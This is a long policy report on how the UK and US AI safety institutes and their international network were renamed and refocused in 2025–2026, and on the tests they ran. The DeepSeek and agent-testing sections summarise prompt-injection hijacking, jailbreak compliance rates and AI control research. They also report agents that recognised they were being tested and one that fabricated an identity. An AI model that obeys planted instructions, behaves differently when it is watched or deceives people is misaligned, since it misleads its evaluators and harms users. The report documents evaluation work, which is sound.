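ARIA is the government's agency for ambitious research. Its planned budget more than doubles, while the institute's falls by 9% and then stays flat. If prices rise by 2% a year, £60 million in 2029–30 will buy about what £55 million buys in 2025–26. The department said in a footnote that the money would "maintain current operations", which is less than the "support and grow" it had agreed to in January. It also warned that all these figures were a guide and that it might move money between programmes. The plan still gave the institute more secure funding than most new public bodies have, because it covered four years at a time when its American counterpart's funding was uncertain for the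 next year.

The AI Security Institute grew from 23 technical staff in February 2024 to more than 100. Its website also advertises priority access to public computing facilities worth over £1.5 billion, and more than £15 million in grants for outside researchers. The interim director, Adam Beaumont, was previously chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ. His background fits Narayan's remark about recruitment, but the other senior staff came mostly from AI companies and universities. Jade Leung, the chief technology officer, had led OpenAI's governance team and was also the prime minister's AI adviser.

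The institute's legal status did not change, although the government had said it would. In its January response to the Action Plan, the government said that it "intends to establish AISI as a statutory body" and would consult on legislation about the most powerful models, with delivery due in spring 2025. A statutory body is based on an act of Parliament, so ministers cannot rewrite its purpose in a speech, as Kyle did with AISI's in February. Neither he nor his department mentioned the plan for a statutory body in any of the four documents about the rename.

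Members of both houses continued to ask about the institute's legal powers. In July 2025 an MP asked whether the government planned to make them statutory. AI minister Feryal Clark did not say yes or no, but replied that existing regulators should regulate most AI systems at the point of use. Baroness Lloyd gave a similar reply in October to a question about binding regulatory functions. Both answers were headed *AI Security Institute*. In February 2026 Narayan told the Joint Committee on Human Rights that the institute's access to unreleased models was unmatched in the world, and that he saw no sign that a different legal design would improve it.

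Narayan's argument depends on the companies continuing to cooperate, and it does not address accountability. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* notes that when a developer refuses early access to a model, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. A statute could require that refusals be reported without giving the institute power to block a release.

### Scope after the rename

In May 2025 the institute published its first research agenda under the new name. techUK's *The UK's AI Security Institute's Research Agenda* (2025) described the institute's mission as "refined" to focus on the most serious risks. A £5 million fund for outside researchers, with grants of up to £200,000, had the same focus. Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research* reported that the fund's subjects were critical to national security, but they included protecting critical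 systems from failure, which an engineer would normally call safety because systems can fail without an attacker.

Ministers also used the vocabulary inconsistently. Vallance told the House of Lords in July that safety in AI was very important and "that is why we formed the AI Security Institute", according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The same month Clark defined the institute's purpose as understanding "the risks posed by advanced AI", without mentioning security. In her October answer Lloyd listed cyber, chemical and biological risks, criminal misuse and autonomous systems. Apart from criminal misuse, which had gained its own team, the same list could have been given in 2023.

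Loss of control stayed in scope throughout the year. When an MP asked in December about autonomous systems that might evade human oversight, Narayan replied that the possibility "warrants close attention" and that the institute's role was to build evidence on it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The institute's website lists seven example research areas. Cyber misuse and safeguards involve an adversary. Alignment, control and autonomy concern models that do not behave as people intend. The last two, human influence and societal resilience, continue part of its earlier work on societal impacts. Meyer's statement that the institute was no longer watching societal risks was therefore too sweeping, although one subject, bias, did disappear.

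The institute also continued to test models. According to Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Legislation* (2025), Lloyd told the Lords in November 2025 that it had tested more than 30 frontier models. It had tested 16 by the end of its first year. The count does not measure how deep the tests went or separate out those done before release.

The new vocabulary appeared in a technology agreement with the United States in September 2025. In the White House's *Memorandum of Understanding*, the two governments gave their institutes "a shared mission to promote secure AI innovation". They planned to exchange staff, develop best practices for measurement and standards, and improve their understanding of the most advanced models. Neither institute still had "safety" in its name, because the Americans had renamed theirs in June.

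## From US AI Safety Institute to Center for AI Standards and Innovation, January 2025 to May 2026

Donald Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. That ended developers' duty to report on their models, so the government again depended on what companies chose to disclose. Meyer (2025) pointed out in *AI safety advocates slam Trump administration's reported targeting of standards agency* that the revocation did not abolish the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department would now decide the institute's future.

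Three days later Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which called for American dominance in AI and for an action plan. Officials took six months to produce the plan. During that time the institute lost its director, prepared to lose most of its staff and was renamed.

### Departures and cuts

Elizabeth Kelly, the institute's first director, announced in early February that she was leaving. NIST's director had left at the start of the year, so neither body had a permanent head. The American delegation to the Paris summit included no institute staff.

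On 19 February, Axios' *Scoop* (2025) reported that NIST was preparing to dismiss 497 people, about 15% of its workforce, and that this would gut the institute. The administration was targeting employees on probation, which usually lasts a year, and most of the institute's staff were new enough to be on it.

Critics of the cuts defended the institute mainly on grounds of national security and competition. Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy said the country would lose its "eyes and ears" for nuclear and biological risks from AI. Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation called the cuts "a gift to China". Neither mentioned bias or discrimination, which had been part of the institute's original remit. Within four months the administration was also justifying the body largely on grounds of national security and competition.

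The actual dismissals were much smaller. On 3 March NIST fired 73 probationary employees, according to Axios (2025). Of these, 42 worked in the offices that handed out semiconductor subsidies, and none were technical staff. The institute's testers therefore kept their jobs in this round. But House members warned, in a letter published by Representative McClain Delaney's office, that a programme encouraging federal employees to resign was already affecting NIST's work and that more cuts were coming. Across the government, federal employment in the physical sciences fell 12% between 2024 and 2025, according to official data reported by AIP, a federation of physics societies. It is unclear how many of the institute's staff left.

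NIST also changed what it asked of outside researchers. The institute ran a consortium of more than 280 companies, universities and other organizations that helped it develop guidelines. In March 2025 WIRED reported that NIST had sent members a revised cooperation agreement, removing mentions of "AI safety" and "AI fairness" and asking them to prioritize reducing "ideological bias". Fairness research usually tests whether a model treats groups of people unequally, while the new wording was about political slant, so NIST was asking its partners to look for a different kind of bias. Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that by April, Trump's directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists as well as their partners.

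### Lutnick's statement, function by function

Howard Lutnick, the new commerce secretary, had praised NIST's AI work at his confirmation hearing in January. He wanted a "light-touch" model in which the United States set voluntary standards and the rest of the world followed them, as he thought had happened in cybersecurity. On 3 June he announced that the institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

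Secretary Lutnick complained in the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025) that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that innovators would "no longer be limited by these standards". The old institute had no power to limit anyone, so the complaint fits Biden's AI policy in general better than it fits the institute. The list of functions that followed was more specific, and much of it was familiar from the old institute.

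| Function in the June 2025 statement | What the old institute did | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Be industry's main government contact for testing and research | Already the main contact for voluntary testing | Little |
| Write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards | Drafted guidelines with its consortium | More emphasis on security |
| Make voluntary agreements with developers | Signed with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 | Adds agreements with outside evaluators |
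| Lead unclassified tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks | Tested models for cyber and biological risks | Narrower wording: "demonstrable risks" |
| Coordinate with defence, energy, homeland security and intelligence bodies | Ran a taskforce with most of them from November 2024 | Little |
| Compare American and adversary AI, and track foreign adoption and competition | Not among its main announced tasks | New |
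| Look for backdoors and foreign influence in adversaries' AI | Not among its main announced tasks | New |
| Oppose "burdensome" foreign regulation and seek American dominance of standards | Chaired the Network and worked on common tests | New aim |

The role of industry contact dates back at least to October 2024, when Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that made the institute the government's primary contact with developers for voluntary testing. The voluntary agreements also predate Lutnick. When NIST announced the first two in 2024, it said they would cover research on capabilities, safety risks and ways to reduce those risks, and that the institute would suggest safety improvements to the companies.

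The important word for testing is "demonstrable". Lutnick gave cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples of demonstrable risks. A tester can show that a model finds a security hole or corrects a mistake in a laboratory procedure. Loss of control is harder to demonstrate before it happens, and Lutnick did not mention it. He introduced his examples with "such as", which left room for work on loss of control, but he gave staff no clear instruction to do it.

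The last function in the table is the furthest from the old institute's work. Kelly's institute had tried to get other countries to test models in compatible ways. Lutnick wanted the center to "guard against" foreign rules that might burden American companies, which is a job for trade diplomats. That job also fits poorly with testing, because a foreign government may wonder whether the center's evaluations are measurements or negotiating positions.

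Lutnick's list omitted the earlier subjects of synthetic content, discrimination and privacy. Kelly had spoken in 2024 of watermarks to distinguish synthetic from real content, according to Nextgov's *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute*. On paper, the June statement changed only the center's scope. It did not change the center's legal powers or announce any money, and the center stayed inside NIST.

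### What the AI Action Plan added

The White House published its action plan on 23 July 2025. In the White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), Trump's advisers wrote that the United States was in a race for "global dominance" in AI. They also called for officials to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks". The text reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025) and the summary in the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026) give the center at least a dozen tasks. Among them, it was to:

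- lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, including chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive weapons;
- study Chinese frontier models for censorship and agreement with Communist Party "talking points", and publish the results "as appropriate";
- help gather intelligence on foreign frontier AI projects;
- work with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on understanding how models work, keeping them under control and making them resistant to attack;
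- write guidance that lets other federal agencies run their own evaluations, and bring them together with researchers at least twice a year;
- help companies protect their AI from hackers and disloyal insiders;
- help set standards for high-security data centres and for responding to AI failures.

The DARPA programme brought back AI control, a subject Lutnick had left out. The House committee defined "AI control" as ensuring that systems remain under human control, which is close to the British institute's definition. The White House justified the research by saying that unpredictable models were hard to use in defence. People worried about loss of control would want much the same experiments for a different reason.

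Some people who work on AI risk welcomed the testing plans. Bullock (2025), in *Ten Highlights of the White House's AI Action Plan*, published by the Institute for Law & AI, was "particularly excited" about the section on national security evaluations, but cautioned that the plan's value would depend on how agencies carried it out. This was a real concern because the plan consisted of recommendations, and the center's budget was too small for it to do a dozen jobs equally well.

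The White House also told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change and diversity, equity and inclusion from its AI risk framework, the voluntary guide that many companies use. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation, September 2025

DeepSeek was already a political target when the center tested it. In April 2025 the House Select Committee on China (2025) called the company "a profound threat to our nation's security", alleging that its app sent user data to China and that it had probably built its model with stolen American technology. In June Lutnick told the center to assess adversaries' AI, and in July the White House asked for evaluations of Chinese models in its action plan. The center published its first one on 30 September. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation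 of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* states that the evaluation responded to the plan.

The center compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5 mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). It used 19 benchmarks covering capability, cost, security and political content. Some were public, and the center built others with universities and other agencies.

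- **Capability:** the best American model beat DeepSeek V3.1 on almost every benchmark. The gap was widest in software engineering and cyber tasks, where the American model solved over 20% more tasks.
- **Cost:** one American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance on 13 benchmarks.
- **Hijacking:** testers planted malicious instructions in material that an AI agent would read while doing a task. Agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times more likely to obey them than agents built on the American frontier models.
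- **Jailbreaking:** with a common technique for getting around safeguards, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models.
- **Political content:** DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading party narratives as the American ones.

The cost result is the easiest to misread, because the headline finding suggests that American models in general are cheaper, which one well-chosen model cannot show. The cheaper American model was GPT-5 mini, as Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) noted, and Daily Security Review's *NIST Flags DeepSeek Adoption Over Security, Censorship and Cost Concerns* cautioned that the center had compared DeepSeek's V3.1 with a smaller model. That comparison is defensible, since customers care more about price and performance than size.

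*DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) reports that DeepSeek's models echoed Chinese government narratives in about 5% of answers in English and 12% in Chinese, against 2–3% for the American models. Most answers therefore did not contain them, and the gap in English was roughly twofold. The center chose to measure Chinese government propaganda, using American models as a baseline, and NIST's summary describes no comparable test for the narratives of any other government.

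The jailbreaking result has a different limitation, because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and anyone who downloads a model can add or remove protections. In a later assessment of a Chinese model, GLM-5.2, the center conceded that users who run an open-weight model themselves can get around its safeguards, according to NIST. A refusal rate therefore measures how a model behaves as supplied, which matters to a business that installs it unchanged but much less to a determined attacker. The hijacking test is less affected, because the user is the victim and has no reason to remove the protections.

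Lutnick went beyond the numbers when he said that "American AI dominates, with DeepSeek trailing far behind", and that relying on foreign AI was "dangerous and shortsighted". Five months earlier, the House committee had quoted an unnamed American executive who put the US lead at about three months. Politicians who wanted action against DeepSeek could use either a small gap or a large one to argue for it.

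Testing these models also made technical sense. Downloads of DeepSeek's models had risen by nearly 1,000% since January, and Peter Kyle had told Britain's institute to test models from any country. Politics shows more in the choice of comparisons and the secretary's commentary than in the decision to test a popular product.

### DeepSeek V4 and the eight-month gap, May 2026

The center kept testing Chinese models. Its evaluation of Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking found that the model's answers agreed with about 26% of party talking points in Chinese and 7% in English, according to NIST. The center had expanded its set of questions since September, so these scores are not comparable with the earlier ones.

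On 1 May 2026 it published a more careful study of DeepSeek's new model, V4 Pro. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* covers capability and cost, and concludes that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier. The center used nine benchmarks in five domains. These are some of the results:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.5 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
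| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking) | 71% | 46% | 32% | 32% (estimate) |
| PortBench (rewriting software in another language) | 78% | 60% | 41% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract reasoning) | 79% | 63% | no score | 46% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 81% | 79% | 73% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 96% | 91% | 87% | 90% |
| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | 100% | 92% | 90% | 97% |
| Overall score | 1260 ± 28 | 999 ± 27 | 749 ± 46 | 800 ± 28 |

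To get the overall score, the center borrowed a method from school testing called item response theory. It treats each model as a student with an ability *θ* and each task as an exam question with a difficulty *δ*. The probability that model *i* solves task *j* depends only on the difference between the two:

$$p_{ij} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\theta_i - \delta_j)}}$$

The center estimated each model's ability and each task's difficulty from the results, then converted the abilities to a scale on which 200 points triple the odds of success. GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than DeepSeek, so its odds of solving a given task are about 12 times as high. On a task that DeepSeek has an even chance of solving, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The center also plotted scores against release dates and found that DeepSeek V4 performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months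 earlier.

DeepSeek's own figures put V4 level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. They differ from the center's figures mostly because of the choice of benchmarks. On well-known public tests such as GPQA and the mathematics contests, V4 was close to the American models and sometimes ahead of Opus 4.6. It fell well behind on hacking, PortBench and ARC-AGI-2. The center said it had committed to its benchmarks before seeing results. Two of them, PortBench and a restricted version of ARC-AGI-2, were not public, so developers were unlikely to have trained on the answers. The center also reproduced DeepSeek's GPQA result to check that it was running the model properly.

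These precautions make the center's estimate more credible than the developer's, but outsiders cannot rerun a private test. The center also gave each of the five domains equal weight, so the one hacking benchmark in the V4 results could count for as much as three mathematics benchmarks. DeepSeek's hacking score was an estimate from a sample of the tasks. Another equally reasonable weighting could give a gap of six months or ten months.

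The cost comparison now favoured DeepSeek. V4 was cheaper than GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven benchmarks, ranging from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model left after the center excluded those that performed much worse or cost much more per token (the unit of text by which companies bill). The center counted only tasks that both models solved, and left out two benchmarks for technical reasons. The comparison is as narrow as the one in 2025, but its publication is evidence that staff could report a result unwelcome to the secretary, who had called American AI dominant.

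The programme won the center support in Congress. Republican senator Ted Budd praised the center's public work on Chinese models in a letter (Senator Budd's office, 2026), after reports in June that the White House had told the center to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

### American developers and a change of director

The center kept working with American companies under its new name. Anthropic and OpenAI both published accounts of their work with it and with the British institute. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for independent checks on AI companies, cites these accounts. The center also signed agreements with new kinds of partner. NIST lists a research agreement with OpenMined, a non-profit, and an arrangement with the General Services Administration to support evaluations when the government buys AI. The arrangement with the General Services Administration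 gave the center a customer inside government, as the action plan had intended.

These agreements depended on goodwill between the administration and the companies, and in 2026 relations with Anthropic broke down. The company refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models, and Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, declared it a "supply chain risk to national security". Around the same time, the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former Anthropic and OpenAI researcher, to direct the center. While he was completing the formalities of joining, the department instead chose Chris Fall, who had run the Energy Department's Office of Science in Trump's first term. Mitchell (2026) first reported the change on 23 April in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, citing unnamed sources and an official who confirmed the choice of Fall.

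The department thanked Burns and said only that it had decided to move in a different direction. The dispute with Anthropic is the obvious explanation, but nobody in the department confirmed it. Concern about a conflict of interest could also have played a part, since Burns would have overseen tests of his former employers and their competitors. The government was also not consistently hostile to Anthropic. Mitchell cited an Axios report that the National Security Agency was using Mythos Preview, a model that Anthropic had released to only about 40 organizations because of its hacking abilities.

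Fall had experience running a large science programme, while Burns had first-hand experience with frontier models. The episode also showed how directly political appointees could influence the center. Congress had never created the director's post by law, so the director had no fixed term or legal protection that would have made such a reversal difficult.

### The consortium loses "safety" too

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the AI Safety Institute Consortium the NIST AI Consortium. NIST said the consortium would now concentrate on measurement, innovation and adoption, and on promoting American AI. FedScoop treated the change as part of the wider shift under Trump.

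The new work programme departs less from the old one than the announcement suggests. Of the six task groups, one restarts the old consortium's work on chemical and biological security. Others cover evaluation methods, the documentation of AI systems, and tools for assessing their risks and impacts. Another, Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations, will look for ways to deal with misinformation, leaks of sensitive data and faulty reasoning in models used for intelligence analysis. A year earlier the White House had told NIST to remove misinformation from its risk framework, so the subject seems to have been acceptable when intelligence agencies needed it addressed.

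The members' agreement now also states that the consortium promotes "innovative and secure" AI, and it limits members' public statements about their participation to a set paragraph, according to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*. Members who want to publish an article about the consortium must send NIST the draft for clearance, but these limits don't apply to everything they write about AI. NIST expected the consortium's work to resume "in earnest" in August 2026, which suggests that the group had done little for some time.

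### A safer name or a different purpose

Evidence for continuity predates the election. Leading AI companies were already asking Congress to keep the institute, and Republicans could apparently support its testing while disliking the term "AI safety". According to GovAI, Kara Frederick, then at the conservative Heritage Foundation and later a special assistant to Trump, said in 2024 that the term had been poisoned, but that she did not want a "Wild West" for AI. The House Science Committee also passed the AI Advancement and Reliability Act that year, which would have authorized a similar center.

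Frederick's remark is the best evidence that a new name could protect the work, but she made it months before the renaming and was not explaining Lutnick's decision. The institute's technical staff had also survived the March dismissals under the old name. Perhaps the institute would have lasted without a new one, though further cuts were still possible.

Paulo Carvao, a researcher at Harvard, argued that the renaming marked a move from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competition (Carvao, 2025). The new tasks support his point about competition. His point about accountability is less convincing, because the old institute also relied on companies' consent and had no duty to publish its findings.

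*Position* (2026), a paper about the limits of testing AI by its behaviour, treats the American and British renamings as part of a general retreat from checking models for catastrophic risks before release. It acknowledges that each change had its own cause, and its claim is more about the "dominant public frame" than about testers' daily work. The paper describes the change in language accurately but overstates the change in American testing, since both Lutnick and the White House kept biological, chemical and cyber risks on the center's list.

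The evidence fits a mixture of the two views. The center kept its tests for severe misuse, dropped most of the language about social harms, and gained a large new job comparing American and Chinese AI. Because the center's budget was small, the new job probably took staff time from the others, and it changed which results the public saw. In late 2024 the institute had published pre-release tests of American models. Between June 2025 and May 2026, every evaluation of an individual model in NIST's news about the center was of a Chinese model, with American models as the comparison. The center may have tested unreleased American models as thoroughly as before, but their users learned much less about the results.

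## The Network drops "safety" from its name, December 2025 to 2026

In early December 2025, members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes confirmed that it would become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. They met in San Diego alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference, with the US center as host. Britain had dropped "safety" from its institute's name ten months earlier, and the United States had done the same six months earlier. The trade press, including *Global AI safety network latest to drop ‘safety’ from name* (Hersey and Yoo, 2025), treated the Network's change as part of a pattern. The Network kept the same ten members, and Britain became its coordinator for 2026.

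### The old mission and the new one

In its 2024 mission statement, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes described its members as technical organizations that would help governments understand the risks of advanced AI and "suggest solutions" to minimize harm. A year later, the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* described the Network as working on measuring and evaluating what advanced AI can do, and mentioned trust, jobs and innovation, but not risk.

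| Subject | Mission statement, November 2024 | Members' statements, December 2025 to July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | "Advance AI safety" and reduce harm | Strengthen the science of evaluation and support "confident adoption" |
| Research | Risks and capabilities of advanced AI | Methods of measurement |
| Testing | Common best practices, possibly with joint tests | Common best practices, written for outside evaluators |
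| Guidance | Shared ways of interpreting results | How to choose, run and check a test |
| Inclusion | Information and tools for countries at all levels of development | Tests that take account of different languages and cultures |

The British government said the change reflected the group's "long-term priorities" and the pace of AI development. Adam Beaumont, the UK institute's interim director, argued that testing had to be global because companies develop and deploy AI globally. AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust in AI a necessity. These are good reasons to have a network, but they applied equally well under the old name, and none of them explains why the network dropped "safety".

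### Washington's part in the change

The obvious explanation is that the United States wanted "safety" removed. Howard Lutnick had already removed it from the US center's name, and JD Vance had mocked it in Paris. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) says the center takes part in the Network to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will keep advocating for US interests there. It leaves out the Network's former name and credits the Network's founding to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which had a different name in November 2024. The new name also includes "measurement", which is NIST's speciality.

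This evidence is all circumstantial. Neither the British nor the American announcement says who proposed the new name or whether any member objected. According to The National (2026), NIST said that renaming its own consortium would help carry out Trump's AI action plan. It gave no such reason for renaming the Network.

Britain also had its own motive for the change, since it had renamed its institute before the Americans did and was about to take over as coordinator. Other members may have accepted the new name without any request from Washington, because if the United States left, the network would lose the home government of most leading developers. American preferences probably mattered, but the public statements don't show whether Washington demanded the change or other members made it as a courtesy.

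### A joint test in ten languages

Members had run two more joint tests in 2025, before the rename. Singapore led the first, which checked whether models' safeguards work as well in other languages as in English. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) lists participants from every member except the United States.

Staff started with 699 English prompts about privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and jailbreaking. They produced more than 6,000 translations in Cantonese, Farsi, French, Japanese, Korean, Kiswahili, Malay, Mandarin and Telugu. Singapore ran the prompts on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable, and then people who knew the language judged the answers too.

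On average, human reviewers accepted 85.1% of one model's answers and 73.7% of the other's. Results in most languages were slightly worse than in English, though generally within 10 to 15 percentage points. The models did worst on jailbreaking prompts. In Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili, at least one model gave acceptable answers to only about half of them. On privacy, surprisingly, both models did worse in English than in the best of the other languages.

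The AI judge was less reliable than the institutes wanted, disagreeing with the human reviewers on 18.9% of answers in Japanese and 15.0% in Telugu. Often a model had given a warning followed by harmful help, and the judge had accepted the answer because of the warning. In one case, a user asked about running a DNA test on a named person's hair. The model advised consulting a lawyer but also explained what the sample would need. The judge accepted this answer, but the human reviewer did not.

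Translation caused problems that scoring rules could not fix. The Canadian team noted that a prompt about copying T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* could not test for copyright violations under Canadian law, because the poem's copyright had expired there in 2016. Each language was also tested in only one run, and most had few reviewers, so small differences between languages mean little.

### Testing agents

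In July 2025 the Network published early results from a third joint test, which covered AI agents, at a meeting in Vancouver. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) calls it the Network's largest test to date. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on hacking. The United States did not take part, although the hacking team used test code that the US center had written.

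For the tests on fraud and leaks, the teams prepared 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some were openly malicious, such as finding a fake passport. Others were innocent but exposed the agent to a planted instruction, such as one to send the user's money to a stranger. The rest were innocent but easy to get wrong, such as posting a file of tweets, one of which contained a password. The tools were simulated, so the agents could not cause real harm.

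One model passed about 46% of tasks on average across languages, and the other about 23%. These rates are far below those in the multilingual test, but an agent could fail without behaving dangerously, by refusing an innocent request or, in some tasks, by using a tool incorrectly. In English, agents failed to carry out about 30% of the innocent tasks. The pass rate therefore reflects both safety and competence. With 156 tasks, a pass rate near 50% has a standard error of about four percentage points, so many of the gaps between languages could be due to chance.

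The Canadian team found an example of why the mixture matters. Agents working in Farsi were harder to hijack with planted instructions than agents working in English. The team concluded that the agents were worse at following the attacker's instructions in Farsi, rather than more cautious. It expected them to become less safe in Farsi as their command of the language improved.

In English, reviewers also saw at least seven cases in which an agent's reasoning suggested it had realized it was in a simulation. One agent made up an identity and applied for a US social security number, while warning that such exercises should be used responsibly. If an agent behaves differently because it has noticed the test, the result doesn't reliably show what it would do for a real user.

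The AI judges did worse here than in the multilingual test. One disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 36% of tasks, depending on the language, and the other on 23% to 41%. The AI judges tended to be too lenient, and disagreements were most common in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili.

The EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests with two other members, the UK institute and Australia, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They ran two open models on 119 puzzles, changing one setting at a time. The choice of puzzle set affected the results more than any setting did. Doubling the amount of text a model could process per attempt, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, brought almost no extra successes.

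Faults in the tests also caused some failures. On one of the two puzzle sets, a keyword search found signs of technical problems, such as missing files or failed downloads, in 13% of one model's failed attempts and 40% of the other's. The instructions for one puzzle gave a file's name as "encrypt.txt" when it was actually "encrypt.py", and that mistake caused four of ten attempts to fail. An institute that looked only at the final scores would have attributed such failures to the model.

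### Who ran the models

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined what each member did in all three joint tests. The institutes that led a test also ran the models and built the tools for analysing the results. Kenya's role grew from reviewing Kiswahili answers to writing ten new fraud tasks, with their own tools, for the agent test, but there is no record of it running a model in any of the three tests. Its tasks went to the lead institute, which scored them by its own rules.

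The researchers argue that taking part in a test does not enable a country to decide what counts as harm or to repeat the test later. There is no record of Canada running models either, which weakens any simple explanation based on wealth. Adan and colleagues acknowledge that the documents can't show whether Kenya and Canada wanted a larger role. Still, the mission statement had promised to help more countries take part in the science of AI safety, and a country that only supplies tasks and translations depends on others to do the testing.

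They found no joint test by the Network after July 2025. Some members have worked together in smaller groups. The Singapore AI Safety Institute and its Korean counterpart gave AI agents 12 realistic office and customer service tasks and found that an agent could finish a task correctly and still mishandle private data.

### From joint tests to written guidance

After San Diego, the Network concentrated on writing down good practice. In February 2026, days before the summit in India, it published eight points of agreement, which the UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* sets out. Members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, explain their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, report uncertainty, check transcripts for faults, and consider different languages and cultures. The joint tests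 had shown why several of these points matter.

The same document lists five questions that members and companies had left open:

- whether a test needs a "risk model", a theory of how the thing it measures could lead to real harm;
- what evaluators should put first when money, staff and time are short;
- how much to publish when details could help someone misuse a model;
- how flexible a standard report template should be;
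- how to test a complete AI system, not just the model inside it.

The question about risk models concerns the group's basic purpose. The UK institute already planned its own tests around risk models, but people at the meeting noted that some tests, such as public benchmarks, do not measure risk. Leaving the question open is easier for a group devoted to measurement than for one devoted to safety.

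Members met again in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference, and completed their first full guidance document. NAAIMES's *Best Practice* (2026), which uses the Network's new initials, gives practical advice to outside evaluators who run existing automated tests. It recommends setting aside 20% to 30% of the questions for the final test and never looking at them while adjusting prompts. It also recommends comparing AI judges with human reviewers and watching for models that cheat or recognize that they are being tested.

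NAAIMES kept the scope narrow, leaving out tests of safeguards, agents, a model's behavioral tendencies, and how much a model helps a person do something dangerous. It also left out the interpretation of results, which had been one of the four priorities in 2024. NAAIMES refers readers to a draft NIST guide for much of the detail, so the American center had considerable influence on the content, whatever part it played in the name change.

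The UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) summarizes separate posts in which individual members addressed some of the open questions. Canada favoured publishing as much as possible while withholding dangerous details, such as test questions about chemical or biological weapons. France advised evaluators with few resources to start from the decision their results would inform. Singapore discussed how to test whole systems. Each post gave only its own institute's view, and the joint guidance still described the question of priorities as open.

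### The India AI Impact Summit

In February 2026, India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi, the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). The hosts chose a Sanskrit motto meaning "welfare for all, happiness of all". According to NewsX, India's IT minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, said the event had brought in more than $250 billion in infrastructure commitments. The organizers of the Paris summit, which India had co-chaired, had also wanted investment and wider access to AI, and India went further in the same direction.

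MeriTalk lists the seven "pillars" of the New Delhi Declaration as wider access to AI resources, economic growth and social good, secure and trusted AI, science, social empowerment, skills, and efficient and resilient systems. None is about testing or institutes. The closest is secure and trusted AI, where the signatories called "secure, trustworthy and robust AI" the foundation for trust and for economic and social benefits. GDN Online reported that the declaration contained only voluntary initiatives and no concrete commitments. It therefore gave the institutes no support comparable to what they had received at Seoul.

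The weaker text, the New Delhi Declaration, attracted more signatures. News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) counted 88 countries and international organizations. A few days later, the Global Government Forum's *Declaration on leveraging AI ‘for growth and good’ endorsed at global summit* (2026) put the total at 89 countries and the EU. The signatories included China, Russia and Iran, as well as the United States and Britain, which had refused to sign in Paris a year earlier. A document acceptable to all these governments was unlikely to include much about who should test whose models.

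The United States used the summit to promote its own industry. Brookings describes announcements on financing exports of American AI and an initiative by the US center on standards for AI agents. The declaration gave the institutes no new job, but they still used the summit to meet, since the Network had planned to compare lessons and agree its next priorities in New Delhi.

### Newer bodies that kept "safety"

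Many national institutes kept "safety" in their names, including those of Canada and Singapore. Australia announced its AI Safety Institute in November 2025, days before the Network dropped the word, and gave it the job of monitoring and testing advanced AI and advising the government on risks. In July 2026 the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Best practice for automated evaluation of large language models* (2026) credited that institute with Australia's contribution to the Network's guidance.

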